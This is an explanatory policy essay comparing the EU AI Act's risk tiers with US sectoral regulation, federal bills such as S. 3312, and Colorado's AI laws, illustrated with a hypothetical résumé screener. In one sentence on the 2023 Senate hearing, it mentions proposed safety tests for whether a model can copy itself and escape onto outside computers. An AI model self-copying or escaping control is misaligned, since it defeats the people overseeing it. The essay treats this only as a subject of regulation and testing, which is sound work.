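# Should the United States adopt a risk-tiered, economy-wide AI law like the EU AI Act?

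## How the EU AI Act sorts AI by risk, and what the United States has instead

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation 2024/1689) entered into force in August 2024 and applies in stages. It is a horizontal law, meaning a single law that covers AI in all industries, and it sorts AI into risk tiers, which are legal categories with stricter duties for higher risks. The United States has no federal law of this kind. It relies on sectoral regulation, in which the laws and agencies that already cover lending, hiring, medicine and other fields also cover the AI that companies use in those fields.

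Since 2023, American legislators, companies and campaigners have argued over whether the United States should adopt a law like the EU AI Act. Supporters want companies to find and fix harms before a system reaches the public. Opponents say that American law already forbids most of those harms, and that the new law would impose paperwork on thousands of firms that have hurt nobody.

### The European tiers

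The Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity. Lawmakers sorted AI systems into tiers in advance, mostly by listing uses, instead of having regulators calculate the risk of each product. A company therefore finds its system's tier by looking up the system's use. The Act places duties on both the developer that builds the system (called the "provider") and the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

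The Act's top tier bans some uses of AI outright. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) forbids AI that manipulates people into seriously harmful decisions, social scoring that leads to unjustified treatment, and crime predictions that rest only on a personality profile. It also forbids software that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding abduction victims, and normally need prior authorisation. In 2026 lawmakers added a ban on AI that makes child sexual abuse material or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. That ban applies from 2 December 2026.

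The high-risk tier sits below the bans and carries the Act's main duties. A system can be high-risk because it performs a safety function in a regulated product, such as a medical device or a lift, that must already pass an outside assessment. It can also be high-risk because its use is listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and democratic processes. A system used in one of these areas falls under Annex III only if it matches a specific use on the list.

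Even then, a developer can take its system out of the tier if it poses no significant risk, for instance because it only performs a narrow procedural task. The developer makes that judgement itself, documents it and registers the system in an EU database. In 2025 the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed dropping the registration requirement, but the law firm Cooley reports that legislators kept it and only simplified it. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption. EU law defines profiling as automatically processing personal data to evaluate people, for example their performance at work.

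Some other systems are subject only to disclosure rules. A chatbot must make clear that it is a machine, and deployers must label deepfakes. The Act places no obligations on the remaining systems. The European Commission estimates that these make up 85% of AI systems, but the estimate dates from the drafting of the proposal, before ChatGPT existed, so it is a weak guide to today's market.

The Act regulates general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, separately from its list of uses, because their developers cannot know everything customers will do with them. As a rule of thumb, the Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it generates language, images or video and its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Its developer must document the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. If training took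 more than 10^25 operations, the Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk". The developer then has two weeks to notify the Commission, and must assess and reduce the dangers the model poses to public health, security and society. The developer may contest this classification with evidence that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones, and the Commission may also apply it to models below the threshold.

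This last track resembles what Americans call frontier-model rules, which place duties on the developers of the most capable models regardless of how people use them. A country could adopt either this track or the high-risk tier without the other.

### Duties, inspectors and fines

Before selling a high-risk system, its developer must:

- run a risk-management process that continues for as long as the system is in use;
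- examine the training data for gaps, errors and bias;
- write technical documentation and build in automatic logs;
- give deployers instructions that state the system's accuracy and known limits;
- design the system so that a person can override or stop it.

The developer also needs a quality-management system and a conformity assessment, the procedure for showing that the AI system meets the requirements. The developer can then attach the CE mark found on European toys and appliances, and register the AI system.

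Deployers have fewer duties. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires them to follow the system's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight, monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. Employers must tell workers before using a high-risk system on them, and deployers must tell people when an Annex III system makes or helps make a decision about them. A separate article requires public bodies, lenders and some insurers, but not ordinary private employers, to assess the effect on fundamental rights before they start using a system.

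Developers mostly do the first check of whether their own systems comply with the Act. Among the Annex III uses, only biometric systems can require an outside assessor, according to the recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act this year. The Act is therefore largely not a licensing regime for hiring or credit software. National authorities can later demand documents and order a system off the market. The AI Office, a part of the Commission, supervises general-purpose models and most systems that a company builds on its own model.

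Fines scale with worldwide turnover. The ceilings below come from artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII* and the European Commission's *Article 101*. For each ceiling, the higher of the two figures applies.

| Rules | Apply from | Highest fine |
|---|---|---|
| Bans | 2 February 2025 (sexual imagery: 2 December 2026) | 7% of turnover or €35 million |
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025; Commission enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
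| Disclosure | 2 August 2026 | 3% or €15 million |
| High-risk, stand-alone | 2 December 2027 | 3% or €15 million |
| High-risk, in products | 2 August 2028 | 3% or €15 million |

Small firms face the lower figure instead. A company with €10 billion in turnover risks a €300 million fine for breaching a high-risk duty, while one with €20 million in turnover risks €600,000.

### The delay of 2026

The Digital Omnibus on AI (Regulation 2026/1744), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed both high-risk deadlines to the dates in the table. Stand-alone high-risk systems originally had to comply by 2 August 2026, and high-risk AI in products a year later.

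The official explanation for the delay is mostly that the technical standards and many of the national supervisory authorities were late. The standards matter because the Act requires, for example, an "appropriate" level of accuracy and leaves them to specify how a developer can show it. The European Parliament and Council of the EU concluded that keeping the old date would raise costs without justification. Competitiveness was also a reason. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Council's statement on the final vote, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna presented the law as a step towards "a more competitive European Union".

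Lawmakers kept every risk category and added bans, which gives supporters of the model some ground for calling the delay a scheduling problem. But they also moved AI in machinery from the Act's direct coverage to the EU's machinery law, which will get matching safety requirements. For other products, they let the Commission lift particular duties where a sector's own law protects people equally well. Both changes move the Act slightly towards sectoral regulation.

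Opponents have a stronger point about timing. The EU wrote binding duties before anyone had settled how to meet them, and two years later the EU still had not settled this. Neither side has evidence on the central question of how much harm the high-risk duties prevent and what they cost when enforced, because no company has yet had to meet them.

A developer that has sold a model of a system in the EU before the deadline may keep selling that model without complying, as long as its design doesn't change. Systems intended for public authorities have until August 2030 to comply, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

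### What the United States has

Many American laws apply to AI without mentioning it. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, whether a person or a program makes the decision. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles rejected borrowers to specific reasons, even if the lender's model is hard to explain. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices in most industries. The Food and Drug Administration reviews medical devices that contain AI, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls of cars with defective software.

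In some fields, most clearly medical devices, American regulators review AI before it is sold. In hiring, enforcement mostly comes after someone has been harmed, and somebody has to notice the harm and prove it.

The nearest thing to a general federal framework is the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, published in January 2023 by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. It has four functions, which are *govern* (set policies and assign responsibility), *map* (identify where a system will operate and whom it could hurt), *measure* (test for those harms and track them) and *manage* (decide which risks to treat first, and treat them). Much of this overlaps with what the EU requires of developers of high-risk AI systems, but the framework does not sort systems into legal risk tiers, and each organisation decides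 how much risk to accept. The Trump administration has kept the framework, though its July 2025 AI Action Plan called for removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion.

President Biden went further with Executive Order 14110 in October 2023. It told agencies to apply their existing powers to AI and required developers to report training runs above 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Presidents can issue and revoke executive orders quickly because neither step needs a vote in Congress.

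One part of the Biden approach survives in revised form. In March 2024 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the president, issued rules for the government's own AI. Agencies had to identify "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" uses, carry out an impact assessment (a documented review of likely harms), test the system in realistic conditions and monitor it, or else stop using it. In April 2025 the Trump administration's OMB replaced those rules with new ones that merged the two labels into "high-impact AI" but still required testing before use, impact assessments, monitoring and human oversight.

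So an administration that rejects EU-style rules for private companies still uses a risk tier for its own agencies. This is some evidence that the basic method is workable. But it is a weak precedent for regulating the economy, because a government can direct its own staff without outside inspectors or fines, and agency officials can waive the requirements.

### One résumé screener under two legal systems

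Suppose an Ohio company with 60 employees and about €20 million in yearly revenue sells software that scores résumés from 1 to 100. Employers in Columbus and Munich buy it.

In Munich the software is high-risk. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists filtering job applications and screening CVs among the Annex III employment uses. The Ohio company cannot avoid this classification by calling the score an aid, because scoring applicants is profiling. According to Angene's (2026) summary in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, the Commission's draft guidelines still treat a tool as potentially high-risk when a human makes the final decision, if the tool materially influences the choice. From December 2027 the company must therefore meet all the developer duties and appoint a representative inside the EU. It assesses its own compliance. The Munich employer must put a trained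 person in charge of the software and tell applicants about it.

If the company sells the same version in the EU before that date, the grace period covers that version until its design changes significantly. Résumé software changes often, so the grace period may not last long.

In Columbus the company can start selling right away without showing the software to any federal agency, and no general federal law requires a bias test or a notice to applicants. Discrimination law applies once employers use the software. Suppose it passes 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women. Women then pass at 60% of the men's rate, below the 80% line that federal agencies adopted in 1978 as a rule of thumb for suspecting discrimination. Under the doctrine of disparate impact, a rejected woman can sue without proving that anyone intended to discriminate. The employer has to show that the scoring is job-related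 and necessary to the business. If it does, she can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt a less discriminatory method that would work as well.

Her claim would mainly be against the employer. It is less settled whether the software company is also liable. In July 2024, a federal judge in California ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday, a large vendor of hiring software, could face claims as an agent of employers. In May 2025, the judge let age-discrimination claims go forward on behalf of a wider group of applicants.

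All this assumes that the woman suspects the software. She sees only her own rejection, and the figures of 50 and 30 are in the companies' records. Government investigators could once uncover some of what applicants can't see, but in April 2025 President Trump told agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. That September the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces Title VII, moved to close its pending disparate-impact cases. Title VII has not changed, and private suits continue.

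The best argument for a European-style law in hiring seems to be that it makes the party that holds the data responsible for checking for bias. But it does not guarantee a fair result. The Act requires the developer to examine its data for bias and take "appropriate" measures, but it sets no equivalent of the 80% threshold, and the developer assesses its own compliance. An opponent can fairly say that American law at least tests how the software affected applicants, and that a developer could complete every European document and still sell a biased product.

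### Will European rules govern American AI anyway?

Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term "Brussels effect" in 2012 to describe how companies follow EU rules worldwide because making one version of a product is cheaper than making two. If that happens with AI, an American law might add little.

The Act covers any company that puts an AI system on the EU market, wherever the company is based, as well as foreign developers and deployers whose system produces output for use in the EU. But an Ohio company that sells only to American employers hiring in America has no obligations under the Act. What a company that sells in both places does depends on whether it can cheaply separate its EU and US products, and whether the European market is worth the cost of compliance.

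It is hard to make separate European and American versions of a frontier model because a training run is enormously expensive. The safety tests and documentation cover the model itself, so work done to comply with the EU law also applies to the model Americans use. Résumé software is easier to split by market. Logs and a stop button will probably end up in every copy because removing them saves nothing, but registration and notices to applicants can be limited to Europe. Even the bias work done for Europe is of limited use in the United States, since the Act directs developers to use data suited to the place where the system will operate, and tests on German applicants reveal little about race discrimination in Ohio. American applicants would also have no European regulator to complain to.

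Companies sometimes take a third option and keep a product out of Europe. Beginning in 2024, Meta's licences for Llama models that handle both images and text withheld rights from companies and residents in the EU. Meta blamed an unpredictable regulatory environment, though its dispute at the time was mainly over privacy law.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, is the best direct test so far of whether the Act changes what AI developers do in the United States. The code is voluntary and has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Signing it is one way for a developer to show that it complies with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, signed only the safety and security chapter. Acceptance was high, but several of these companies had published their own safety policies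 before the code existed, so it is hard to tell how much the code changed their U.S. practices.

Meta refused to sign the code. Its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, argued that the code created legal uncertainty for developers, went well beyond the Act, and would hold back frontier AI in Europe. Meta must still comply with the Act. A developer that does not sign the code has to prove compliance by other means, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine it if that proof is inadequate.

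## Congress considers risk tiers and licensing, 2023 and 2024

Congress took up AI regulation while the EU Act was still a draft. On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, a Senate Judiciary subcommittee questioned Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive; Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer; and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry. All three asked for regulation. Senator Richard Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever pleading with senators to regulate them (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.*, hearing transcript, 2024).

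IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as lending, while OpenAI wanted the government to license the most capable models regardless of their use. Most later federal proposals took one of these positions or combined them.

### IBM's "precision regulation"

IBM's position was the closer of the two to the EU's. Montgomery (2023), in *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM*, compared AI to a wrench. A person can use a wrench to assemble a desk or an airplane, and the safety rules for those products depend on what they are for, hardly at all on the wrench. She asked Congress to regulate AI the same way, in four parts:

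- Stricter rules for riskier uses. A chatbot that recommends restaurants needs less regulation than a system that supports decisions on credit, housing or jobs.
- A clear definition of the high-risk uses, so that developers and deployers know in advance which rules apply.
- Disclosure. People should know when they are dealing with a machine, and developers should publish technical information about a model's training data and performance.
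- Impact assessments for high-risk uses, including tests for bias. The company would have to attest that it had done them.

When Senator Chris Coons asked whether the EU was heading in the right direction, Montgomery replied that the Act's conception was "very consistent" with precision regulation.

Three weeks later IBM attached conditions in *Responses to Questions for Christina Montgomery* (Montgomery, 2023). Montgomery asked for a federal law that would preempt, or displace, state laws on the same concerns. Existing agencies would enforce it, and individuals would have no right to sue under it. She also saw no need for a new liability framework, because courts could mostly settle such questions under existing common law. She had been more accommodating at the hearing, where she agreed with Senator Richard Blumenthal, the subcommittee's chair, that a duty of care fitted the idea of private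 lawsuits.

Two of these conditions have parallels in the EU Act, which also prevents member states from adding most rules of their own and gives injured people no right to damages. IBM differed from the EU mainly on what a company must do before selling a product and who checks it. It did not ask for a conformity assessment, a CE mark or a body like the AI Office. IBM also left open how strict the federal law would be, whereas the EU replaced national rules with a long and detailed law. Preemption is a much bigger concession if the federal law that replaces the states' rules requires little.

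### Licences for the most capable models

Altman asked for a new agency that would license any AI project above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence. Models would have to pass safety tests before release, including one for whether a model can copy itself and escape onto outside computers. Independent experts would audit the results. He told Senator Mazie Hirono that the scheme was meant for the far more powerful systems he expected later, and that the models of 2023 did not need it.

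Senator Jon Ossoff asked how a law would define the models it covered. Altman said the easiest way was to set a threshold of computing power and adjust it as algorithms improved. He preferred to define the models by dangerous abilities, such as manipulating people's beliefs or helping create new biological agents. A definition based on abilities would target the danger more directly but is hard to write into law. Altman had told Senator Josh Hawley earlier in the hearing that the models' persuasive power was already one of his greatest concerns, so a persuasion threshold might have covered models he wanted to leave unlicensed. The EU and President Biden both later relied mainly on computing power.

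Microsoft published a more detailed plan, *Governing AI: A Blueprint for the Future*, nine days after the hearing. Its president, Smith (2023), explained the plan to the same subcommittee that September in *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly*. He divided AI into three layers, which were applications, models and data centres. For applications, such as a bank's loan software, he mostly wanted regulators to enforce existing laws. For models, he proposed licensing only a small class of highly capable ones, whose developers might have to give notice of large training runs, test for dangerous capabilities, and monitor the models after release. Data centres would need their own licences and would have to check who their customers were, as banks do. Smith also wanted "safety brakes", a reliable way to shut the AI off, in systems that control things like the power grid.

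Both companies had a commercial interest in the design. A company with thousands of staff can comply with licensing more easily than a start-up can, and Microsoft was OpenAI's main investor and one of the largest owners of data centres. Altman acknowledged the problem and said the burden should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few others in the lead. Smith said Congress would have to consider the effect on open-source models, which anyone can download and modify.

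Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, proposed licensing in a one-page outline in September 2023. Their *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (AGORA, 2023) would require developers of "sophisticated general-purpose" models such as GPT-4, and of models used in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, to register with an independent oversight body. To get a licence, they would have to manage risks, test before deployment, govern their data and report serious incidents. People harmed by AI could sue. Companies using AI for consequential decisions, such as those about jobs or loans, would have to tell people and offer a human review.

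Smith welcomed the outline as a strong and positive step. On paper it was stricter than the EU Act, because developers of high-risk software would need a licence, while the EU mostly lets them assess themselves. But the senators did not list the high-risk situations, so the Ohio company could not have known whether it needed a licence for its résumé screener. According to Inside Privacy's *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation* (2023), Blumenthal hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by the end of the year. No licensing bill followed. In 2025 the two senators introduced a bill that covered only advanced AI. It would require developers to submit their systems for testing before deployment, according to MacKenzie's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation*.

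### One model, many uses

Hirono raised the most serious difficulty with IBM's plan. She said a person can ask a general-purpose model for a joke and then ask the same model for something that amounts to election fraud. She did not see how a law based on uses could distinguish between the two requests.

AI safety groups went further. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from advanced technology, called for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 and for new authorities to oversee highly capable AI. That July, Markus Anderljung and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, argued in *Frontier AI Regulation* that rules for frontier models have to apply during development and before release. Their reasons were that dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, that safeguards against misuse are hard to make reliable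 once a model is in use, and that nobody can recall a model after it has been stolen or published.

A list of regulated uses does little against some of these dangers. A hospital or a bank can file an impact assessment, but someone who wants help making a pathogen won't. If a model causes damage during testing, there may be no deployer.

In IBM's written testimony, Montgomery had already called it "a serious error" to regulate AI apart from its applications, arguing that this would arbitrarily hinder innovation and limit the technology's benefits. She argued that rules for uses would also last longer, since they would still apply as the underlying technology changed. Her argument is strong for lending or hiring, where an identifiable company chooses the use and can answer for the result, but weak for anonymous misuse. Altman's plan would instead miss uses such as résumé screening, which needs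 far too little computing power to come near a frontier threshold.

The two approaches deal with different harms, and the EU adopted both. Its 2021 draft regulated AI mainly by listing uses. Legislators added the separate track for general-purpose models while negotiating the final text, after ChatGPT had shown how many uses one model could have.

### The Thune-Klobuchar bill

The federal bill that came closest to European risk tiers was S. 3312. John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced it with six other senators in November 2023. The Senate Commerce Committee later rewrote the bill, and the version it reported on 18 December 2024, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023* (2023), has two main tiers.

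| | High-impact systems | Critical-impact systems |
|---|---|---|
| Uses | Access to housing, jobs, credit, education, health care, insurance or government services | Biometric identification without consent, critical infrastructure, criminal justice |
| Deployer's main duty | Transparency report to the Commerce Department before use and every year after | Risk assessment at least 30 days before release, with an update at least every two years |
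| Certification | None | Deployer certifies its own compliance with federal standards |

The EU puts most of these uses in one high-risk tier and bans a few. S. 3312 banned none and had no tier for frontier models, though it required online platforms to tell users when they were seeing AI-generated content.

To enter either tier, a system had to have a listed use and also pose a "significant risk" to safety or violate people's legal rights. The bill defined significant risk as harm that was, for example, severe or long-lasting, or as a high probability of substantial harm. This second requirement looks like the weakest point of S. 3312, because a company would have had to file only if it concluded that its own product was dangerous or unlawful. Under the EU Act, by contrast, a developer of hiring software starts out in the high-risk tier and must document any claim to an exemption.

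The résumé screener might also have fallen outside the bill because a high-impact system had to make the decision or "substantially replace" human discretion. A score from 1 to 100 that a recruiter reads and weighs may do neither. The EU's draft guidelines, by contrast, cover any tool that materially influences the choice.

If the screener did qualify, who had to report would depend on how the Ohio company offered it. If the company ran it as an online service for employers, the company would count as the deployer and would send the Commerce Department a report on how it manages risk, what the system is for and how it measures errors. Employers who used the service unchanged would not have to report. If the company sold the software for employers to run themselves, the employers would have to report, and the company would have to give them information on the training data and the system's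 known limits. In both cases, no one would have to tell applicants about the screener. A deployer that already followed a federal agency's rules on managing risk would count as compliant, so a bank might have little new to do.

The critical-impact tier was stricter, but deployers did not need government approval before a release. They had 90 days after finishing an assessment to report to the Commerce Department, so the report could arrive two months after release. The department could ask for more information but could not block a release based on the report. Its main power was to write testing standards, with advice from a committee of up to 15 people from companies, universities, consumer groups and unions. Deployers would then certify themselves. The duties applied only to non-governmental organisations, so a police force running its own facial recognition would have been exempt, but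 a contractor running it for the police would not.

Under S. 3312, the department could fine a company up to the greater of $300,000 or twice the value of the AI product for each violation. It could also bar a company that broke the law on purpose from deploying such systems. At the department's request, the Attorney General could ask a court to stop breaches of the certification rules. In the EU, a company with €10 billion in turnover risks a €300 million fine for breaching a high-risk duty. The same company would have risked $2 million under S. 3312 for a violation involving a product worth $1 million.

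The bill sequenced standards and enforcement better than the EU Act did. The department could not enforce certification until it had written the relevant standard, and a new standard would normally take effect between six months and a year later. Companies would not have faced a deadline without knowing how to meet it, the problem that led the EU to postpone its high-risk rules. But a slow or unwilling department could have delayed certification for years.

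IBM endorsed the bill as introduced. *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act of 2023*, a collection of endorsements published by Senator John Thune's office, quotes IBM's vice chairman, Gary Cohn, praising the bill's "balanced approach". That text was narrower than the committee's version because it counted a risk as significant only if it was severe, intense, probable and long-lasting all at once. Measured against IBM's own conditions, the committee's version included no private right to sue, but it did not preempt state law.

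The committee approved the bill on 31 July 2024. Senator John Thune then urged the majority leader, Chuck Schumer, to bring it to a vote, according to *Thune Applauds Passage of Bipartisan AI Bill in Senate Commerce Committee* (Thune's office, 2024). The committee filed its text only about two weeks before that Congress ended, and the full Senate never voted on it. Schumer's schedule can't fully explain the bill's failure, because Thune himself became majority leader in January 2025 and the bill still did not become law.

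### A new agency or the existing ones?

S. 3312 would have given its powers to the Commerce Department and required other agencies to plan oversight in their own sectors. Several senators at the May 2023 hearing wanted a dedicated AI regulator. Lindsey Graham compared AI to nuclear power, where nobody may build a plant without a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Altman and Marcus agreed with him that AI needed its own agency. Montgomery first said no, then told Cory Booker that she could imagine the need for one, but in her written answers she returned to favouring existing regulators.

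Marcus argued that AI posed too many risks, and changed too fast, for agencies to handle it separately on top of their other work. He wanted a Cabinet-level organisation with its own technical staff, and a safety review like the one for drugs before wide release. Montgomery said that existing regulators already had authority in their own fields and that waiting for a new body could delay action on present harms. Coons objected that those regulators lacked money and legal powers, and Montgomery agreed.

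The case for a new agency is much stronger for frontier models than for hiring or credit. To judge whether a credit model discriminates, a new agency would have to learn lending law that banking and consumer regulators have known for decades. Judging whether a model could help someone make a weapon takes people who can test models, and in 2023 no federal regulator had the job of doing that for commercial AI.

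Another argument for an agency was speed. Senator Peter Welch thought Congress could never keep up with the technology and wanted it to create a commission that could, just as it had created the Securities and Exchange Commission to regulate Wall Street. The commission could update its rules without a new statute each time. But Congress would have to pass a law to create it, and most of these proposals have failed at that step.

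Hawley worried about capture, in which an agency ends up serving the industry it oversees. He told the witnesses that this usually happened, and proposed letting injured people sue AI companies instead. Marcus replied that lawsuits can take a decade and that the law had gaps, for example on mass-produced misinformation. He also worried about capture, in the form of licensing rules so burdensome that only big companies could meet them. Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years, said companies would "run circles around" a new agency that lacked money and scientists. His framework with Hawley partly addressed these concerns with strict conflict-of-interest rules for agency staff. Those rules may stop an official from favouring a future employer, but they do not help the agency hire people who understand the models as well as the companies do.

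Existing agencies are vulnerable to capture and to changes in political priorities, as the retreat from disparate-impact cases in 2025 showed. A single AI regulator would be more vulnerable to capture because it would deal with the same few companies every day.

### Schumer's forums and the House Task Force

Schumer tried to build agreement outside the committees. With senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, he held nine AI Insight Forums between September and December 2023, on subjects including jobs, elections and national security. The first brought Altman, Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates together with union and civil-rights leaders. When Schumer asked whether government should have a role in regulating AI, everyone raised a hand. This was limited progress, since Altman and Montgomery had both said in May that it should, while wanting quite different laws.

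The forums were closed to the public. Hawley, a Republican, and Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, both objected that Congress was letting the richest people in technology advise it in private. Schumer argued that senators needed to learn about the subject and that people would speak more frankly behind closed doors.

In May 2024 the four senators published their roadmap. Its most specific recommendation was to raise federal spending on non-defence AI research and development to at least $32 billion a year. They wanted agencies to apply existing consumer-protection and civil-rights laws to AI, and committees to look for gaps in those laws. They supported a federal privacy law and better methods of testing models for risk, and asked committees to consider whether to ban social scoring, as the EU already does. They did not propose a licensing agency or a law with risk tiers. They left most of the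 work of writing a bill to the committees, as National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* noted.

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, and a dozen or so allied organisations answered the roadmap with a "shadow report". They complained that the senators had been precise about funding AI but vague about protecting people from it. That description seems fair. In the senators' defence, committees write the bills, and S. 3312 was already before one. But the roadmap gave that bill no particular priority, and its long list of things to consider put little pressure on anyone to pass it.

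The House's bipartisan Task Force on AI, made up of 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats and led by Jay Obernolte and Ted Lieu, recommended sectoral regulation and step-by-step legislation in its December 2024 report. Its members reasoned that existing law already covers many harms from AI, so Congress should first ask whether a problem is really new. They also thought that regulators who know an industry are best placed to judge AI within it. Obernolte has argued that it is easier to teach the Food and Drug Administration about AI than to teach a new AI agency about patient safety. Because nobody could predict how the technology would develop, the members thought it unwise to try to settle AI policy in a single law.

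That argument is persuasive for medical devices, which an expert agency already reviews before sale. It is less persuasive for hiring software, which no agency reviews in advance. A sectoral approach could fix this if Congress gave the employment regulator the power to require bias tests before use. By the end of 2024, Congress had not done so.

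## States try the model: Colorado, Virginia, Connecticut and Texas, 2024 to 2026

Colorado had already enacted a law of the kind Congress had been debating by the time the House Task Force reported. Senate Bill 24-205, which Governor Jared Polis signed on 17 May 2024, set EU-style duties for high-risk AI systems in most industries. The legislature postponed those duties and then, in May 2026, repealed them before they took effect. Virginia, Connecticut and Texas considered similar bills, but none enacted one in that form.

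### Colorado's 2024 law

The law had one main risk tier, high-risk, which covered AI systems that made a consequential decision or were a "substantial factor" in making one. It banned no uses and had no rules for frontier models. Its aim was also narrower than the EU's, as it targeted "algorithmic discrimination", meaning unlawful differential treatment or impact based on traits such as race, sex, age or disability.

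Developers and deployers had to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable discrimination. Reasonable care is the standard courts apply in negligence cases, and a company can't easily tell in advance what will satisfy it. But a developer that met specified requirements, such as giving deployers information about the system, gained a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care, according to the summary in Plural's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The attorney general would then have had to prove otherwise.

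Deployers could earn the same presumption. They had to run a risk-management programme modelled on NIST's voluntary framework or a similar one, and complete an impact assessment every year and after any major change to the system. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees could skip both if they did not train the system on their own data.

Polis, a Democrat and former entrepreneur, signed the bill "with reservations". In a letter to legislators, he objected to a "complex compliance regime for all developers and deployers" and asked for federal regulation instead (quoted in Pluribus News, *Colorado blazes trail with AI regulation bill*). Attempts to amend the law failed in 2025. That August, legislators moved its start date from 1 February to 30 June 2026 (Werner 2024, *Colorado Governor Signs Landmark AI Consumer Protection Bill into Law*, later update). In March 2026 Polis released a replacement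 framework that relied on notices and dropped bias audits and detailed mitigation plans.

### xAI and the Justice Department go to court

On 9 April 2026 xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, to block the law. The company argued that a model's output is speech, and that a duty to remove bias would force it to change what its model expresses. It also argued that the law favoured one viewpoint over another, because its definition of discrimination exempted the use of AI to "increase diversity or redress historical discrimination".

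The Justice Department joined the suit on 24 April with an equal-protection argument. It said that requiring companies to watch for disparities would pressure them to adjust their systems by race or sex until the disparities disappeared, and that such adjustments would themselves be discrimination (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *xAI v. Weiser*, 2026).

Companies do face that pressure, but they can often respond to it lawfully. Since 1991, federal law has forbidden employers to adjust test scores by race or sex. If a résumé screener passes too few women because it penalizes gaps in employment, the developer can remove that criterion and still score everyone by the same rules. The department's argument would also threaten disparate-impact rules in general, not just Colorado's law, since any such rule gives employers a reason to monitor their outcomes by group.

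No court has ruled on these claims. All three parties asked for a pause because legislators were likely to rewrite the law, and on 27 April a magistrate judge temporarily barred Weiser from starting any enforcement or investigation. The order also covers any replacement enacted in the same legislative session. Polis had published his framework before xAI sued, so the lawsuit did not start the rewrite, though it may have sped it up.

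### The 2026 replacement

Senators introduced the new bill, SB 26-189, on 1 May. The Senate passed it 34–1 and the House 57–6, and Polis signed it on 14 May, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). If the bill had failed, the 2024 law would have taken effect on 30 June, so even a legislator who wanted no AI law had a reason to vote yes. That makes the wide margins weaker evidence of agreement.

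Suppose the Ohio company sells its résumé screener to an employer in Denver with 200 staff. The two laws compare as follows.

| Duty | 2024 law (never applied) | 2026 law (from 1 January 2027) |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable care against discrimination | Developer and employer | None beyond existing discrimination law |
| Risk-management programme | Employer | None |
| Impact assessment | Employer, every year and after major changes | None |
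| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Developer and employer | None |
| Documentation for the employer | Uses, data, limits and bias testing | Uses, data, limits and instructions for human review |
| Notice to applicants | Before the decision | Before the decision; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation of a rejection | Main reasons and the AI's role | The decision and the AI's role, within 30 days |
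| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes, but not of scores or predictions |
| Human review | Where technically feasible | Where "commercially reasonable" |

A rejected applicant in Denver will therefore learn that software scored her, which her counterpart in Columbus may never find out. She can ask for a review by a trained person who has the authority to reverse the decision and must look at the underlying evidence, not simply defer to the score. This could help her a good deal if the software misread her résumé.

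It will help her much less if the software is biased. The 2026 law does not require anyone to calculate pass rates like those in the earlier example, where 50 of every 100 men and 30 of every 100 women passed. The 2024 law would have required her employer to assess the risk of discrimination every year, but not to show her the results. Only the attorney general could have demanded the assessment.

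Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) does add one protection. Developers as well as deployers can be liable under the state's discrimination laws, each according to its share of the fault, and contract terms that shift liability for one company's conduct onto the other are void. So the Ohio company could have to pay if an employer used the screener as intended and it discriminated unlawfully. The federal court in *Mobley v. Workday* has only begun to work out when a vendor is liable. An applicant who can prove discrimination may gain more from the Colorado clause than from an assessment, which she would never have seen.

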